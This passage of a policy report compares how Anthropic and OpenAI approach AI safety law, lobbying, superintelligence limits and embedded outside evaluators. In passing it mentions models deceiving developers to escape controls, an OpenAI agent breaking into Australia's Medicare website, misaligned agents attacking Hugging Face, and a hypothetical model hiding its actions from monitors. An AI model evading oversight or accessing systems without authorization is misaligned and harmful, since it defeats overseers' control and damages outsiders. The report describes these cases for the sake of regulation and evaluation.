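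The company could easily afford a short delay. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has since raised more than $100 billion. That would cover the payments for at least three years without revenue, or about two years if total commitments are closer to Mowshowitz's estimate of $800 billion and fall due over the shorter period. The company would still be earning money from its existing models, so a delay of a few months would hurt it commercially but not threaten its survival.

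Investors cannot compare these disclosures with OpenAI's. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, and Altman later signaled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Paypers reports that a listing could come as early as 2027. OpenAI would then have to explain to investors its mission-only rule on safety.

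### What AI laws require

California, New York and the European Union have the most detailed rules for frontier developers.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
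| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | For the most capable models: test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

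Illinois's SB 315 adds requirements from a third state. California's strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they cover the largest developers and exempt most start-ups.

SB 53 turns some voluntary commitments into legal ones. A large developer can be fined for ignoring its published safety framework or for making a materially misleading statement about following it. But the developer writes the framework itself, and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's original promise to pause had still been in its framework in 2026, California could have penalized the company for breaking the promise, but not for withdrawing it first.

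The reporting duty in SB 53 is also narrow. It covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website hurt nobody, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. A law that also covered unauthorized access to outsiders' computers would have required one.

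SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar gap. They bar retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Independent evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the fall after a dispute over outside communications could find it hard to rely on these protections, even if their account is correct.

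The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic takes in $35 billion a year, or $1 million about every 15 minutes. The limit on the European fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 could have reached about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. The limit will rise steeply as the company grows. The European Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, which may matter more than a fine to a company in a close race.

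The US government took a more direct step in June 2026, when an order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November, Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.2. Unlike a California fine, the order affected the product itself as well as the company's costs. Legal preparation therefore has to include plans for losing a model suddenly, such as keeping an older one that hospitals and other customers can switch to. A government can stop a model much faster than a court can decide a shareholder's lawsuit. Outsiders will find it hard to judge such an order unless the government publishes its evidence.

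### A shareholder challenges a halt

Suppose Anthropic's board delays a model because tests suggest that it hides its actions from the company's monitors. The model would have earned $4 billion in six months. An investor sues the directors for failing to balance her interests against the mission. Her 25,000 shares, worth about $2.4 million at the closing price on the first day of trading, are enough to let her bring the case.

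The court would ask whether the directors had read the test results, whether any of them had a personal conflict, and whether a sensible person could have made the same choice. It would not ask whether the delay was wise. If the minutes showed that the directors discussed the tests and the lost income, the plaintiff would almost certainly lose. The directors' own Anthropic shares would not usually count as a conflict. The plaintiff would have a much better chance if a director had a large stake in a competitor that benefited from the delay, or if the board had acted on a rumor.

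Directors of an ordinary company would probably win too, because courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision, and a board can argue that avoiding a disaster protects profits. The public benefit form helps most when that argument is weak, for instance if the harm would fall on strangers who could never sue the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could then defend the delay even while admitting that it costs shareholders money.

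At OpenAI, the lost $4 billion would be legally irrelevant to a question of safety, so the investor's claim would be even weaker. The rule also makes it easier to imagine a suit against OpenAI's directors for releasing the model. If emails showed that the directors had released it to meet a revenue target despite the same test results, the directors would have broken the company's charter. Someone would still have to obtain the emails and want to sue.

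Anthropic's directors would have a better defense if they discussed the tests before releasing the model than if nobody had shown them the tests. If they had discussed them, they could point out that their duty to balance interests does not specify which interest should prevail. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they made no serious effort to monitor how its models behave. Delaware law thus comes closer to requiring directors to find out about a danger than to requiring them to act cautiously once they know.

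If Anthropic's published framework required a pause, the directors would have less freedom but the strongest defense in court. SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework, so they could answer the investor that they were obeying the law. A statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" gives them less protection because it leaves the choice to them.

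## What companies advise governments, and what they lobby for

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask governments for stricter rules on frontier AI than they did two years ago. Anthropic asks for more than OpenAI does, including giving governments the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI's political record is harder to reconcile with its advice. It opposed California's first major AI safety bill. Its president, Greg Brockman, has called for limits on superintelligence while helping to fund a political committee that campaigns against state AI laws.

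### What the two companies recommend

In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which mainly require developers to disclose risks and report incidents. It also wants a federal law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would support federal law overriding state laws on the same risks (pre-emption) once Congress has passed a "comprehensive" law.

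Pre-empting state laws is reasonable if the federal law is at least as strict as the laws it replaces, but OpenAI doesn't promise to oppose a weaker federal law. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also leave companies liable for harm under ordinary law even if they met every new requirement.

Anthropic had earlier focused on transparency, but in June 2026 it began calling for mandatory testing. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation regulators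 can ground an unsafe aircraft.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He noted that some agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

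At the end of November he proposed five elements for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
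4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fifth element would hold every developer to something close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February. This fits Anthropic's argument that such promises work only when competitors are bound by them too. Representative Greg Casar thinks the whole proposal is too weak, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

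Anthropic has started on the fourth element, but with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

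### Limits on superintelligence, and how to measure them

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day, November 30. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

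They want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of *p*₁, then *p*₂ and so on for *N* pieces, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

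For example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI has published the scores of its base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

The measure is useful because a model can keep improving on it long after reaching full marks on an exam, and because a developer can calculate it during training, before the model can act as an agent. If several companies reported it the same way, outsiders could see a jump in the underlying models without waiting for a release.

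Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores miss gains from step-by-step reasoning and are hard to compare between companies. The first problem is serious because Epoch AI attributed the recent acceleration in AI to reasoning models. The second arises because two equally good models can have different scores if they divide text differently. If both assign the same total probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 80, a perplexity of 4 for the first corresponds to about 5.7 for the second. Companies could avoid this by measuring uncertainty per character of an agreed text, but OpenAI's published scores were measured on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

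Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were already better than people at predicting the next piece of text, though they were far from superintelligent. A perplexity threshold could limit how fast models improve, but other tests would be needed to judge how far ahead of people the models were. A perplexity score also doesn't show whether a model will obey its instructions. Altman and Brockman partly address this by proposing that permission to cross the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

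*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested limiting the growth of AI capabilities to a certain rate per year and creating an international authority with powers of inspection, whereas the new proposal includes a measure but no inspector. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

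### Positions on particular laws

A company's positions on bills are more informative than its essays, because a bill can impose costs on the company. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits, but California's governor vetoed it. SB 813 would have let California authorize private organizations to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits. A dash means the company has no known clear public position.

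| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Sought amendments, then cautiously favorable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules; supported the law by June 2026 | – | Called it a positive step |
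| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | Supported | Supported | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois | Supported | Supported | – | – |
| SB 813, California (introduced 2025) | – | – | – | – |
| Federal pre-emption | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws; wants states free to go further | Supports it alongside a comprehensive federal law | Supported it in 2025 | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, according to the *Financial Times* |
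| Political committees | Gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 | Brockman donated personally to Leading the Future | – | Set up its own committees in 2025 |

Anthropic disagreed with much of the industry in opposing the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei argued that the ban would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He preferred a national transparency standard, which would have written into law much of what Anthropic said it already did.

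Both companies later changed what they asked for.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2024: would support SB 1047 only with amendments | August 2024: its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Legislators had adopted many of the changes it wanted |
| Anthropic | June 2025: a national transparency standard | June 2026: mandatory tests and a power to block models | Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models carry real risks |
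| OpenAI | August 2024: opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal rules | June 2026: supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Similar state laws can reduce fragmentation and lead to a federal framework |

OpenAI's position has changed less than it seems. The laws it now supports are milder than SB 1047, and it still wants federal law to replace them eventually. But it now wants federal law to pre-empt a narrower range of state laws. In October 2025, Dean Ball and another policy writer, Anton Leicht, proposed that AI safety advocates accept broad pre-emption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* rejected this and suggested pre-empting only state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI's 2026 agenda is closer to Transformer's suggestion, although Ball joined the company soon after the agenda appeared.

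### Political committees and subpoenas

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife. It supports candidates who favor a single national approach to AI over separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI now supports. Public First Action, which received Anthropic's $20 million, backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

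Transformer doubted that the industry's committees would have much effect, because there is little evidence that a similar committee for the cryptocurrency industry had changed election results. But money can influence legislators without changing election results. A state senator who expects a rich committee to attack her over an AI bill may decide not to introduce it, and nobody will be able to count that decision among the committee's effects.

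During its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, more than the public had first realized. One was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon defended the subpoena as a way to find out who funded Encode, which had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Kwon's explanation might justify questions about funding, but it is a weak reason to ask for messages about legislation.

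### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific promise for xAI.

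Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without permission, but those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval.

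OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms in detail.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Staff or duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
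| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff it can interview and may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | No duration announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
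| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | No duration announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements do not meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also said that conversations with staff help evaluators find what they have missed.

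Under Apollo's terms, an employee without prior approval can contact the evaluators, but OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a manager is therefore unlikely to contact them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

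OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects mainly that OpenAI decides much of what each evaluator can examine. The objection is sound, although the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. A reviewer who can inspect only one large training run may miss a problem in the next, even if the review itself is excellent.

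Anthropic's arrangement is better but has limits too. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Redactions also limit what readers can check, as METR's November report showed.

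### The White House Accord and proposals for audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

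OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of keeping the Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well satisfy the Accord. They could still fall short of Altman's earlier promise. The Accord gives OpenAI an easier standard to cite, because an audit can be independent without giving the auditor the same access as an employee.

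METR has proposed a more demanding one. In July 2026, it set out the questions an outside investigation of a misalignment incident should answer, what access the investigation might need and how investigators should share their findings. In October it added that experiments on unreleased models should ideally come with access to the company's training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. METR would benefit from more access, but its proposal is specific enough for others to judge.

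Miles Brundage's institute proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026, from the kind of limited outside testing that already exists to audits strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. With such a scale, a company could no longer describe a six-week review of some tests and a permanent team of investigators in the same terms. SB 813 would have given certified developers legal protection. This would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a certified model might have found it harder to win compensation. Amodei's proposal avoids that problem by keeping liability in place.

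### Sincerity, self-interest or disagreement

The case that a company's policy advice is sincere is strongest for Anthropic. Saanya Ojha, a newsletter writer, observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Several of his proposals would also hurt the leading company most. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using its best model for research, a competitor a few weeks behind could catch up.

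Critics suspect that the appeals are good marketing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissing Anthropic's June call for the option to pause as "cost-free" rhetoric before its stock market listing. That criticism was fair in June but is weaker now that the company has delayed training its next model, although the six-week delay is short.

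Some of the advice would nevertheless help established companies. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it finds Anthropic's leaders sincere. The export controls Amodei supports would hold back Chinese competitors in particular. Mandatory tests also cost a large company a smaller share of its income than a small one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely exempt smaller companies, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the extra work.

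OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common limits. It said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage in another pause and keep a leading company from extending its lead. The proposal may still be sincere, since a company can want a rule both because it reduces danger and because it restrains competitors.

Disagreement inside the companies explains some of the rest. Achiam publicly criticized his own employer's subpoena. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he asked colleagues why they were still negotiating with evaluators over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. But disagreement between people cannot explain why Brockman both funded Leading the Future and co-wrote the proposal for limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may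 favor limits that developers agree on among themselves but not rules that each state imposes. The second view would be consistent, but the public would have to rely on companies to enforce their own agreement.

The best evidence of companies' motives would be the amendments they request in private. Lobbying disclosures usually list the subject and the amount spent, but not the wording a lobbyist wanted. If Anthropic publicly supported a 90-day wait and privately asked for exceptions that only its research could use, that would be strong evidence of self-interest. Legislators could publish the drafts they receive from companies, which would also protect companies whose private requests match their public advice.

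Congress could test companies' support for AI regulation by putting the provisions that help a company and those that cost it money in separate bills. Anthropic's support would be more convincing if it backed mandatory waits in a bill without export controls, and OpenAI's if it backed strict federal testing without pre-emption of state laws. Outsiders would need dated internal messages showing who objected and who decided to be able to detect disagreement inside a company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, might reveal some of these messages. The state alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, so the state's lawyers have good reason to request them.
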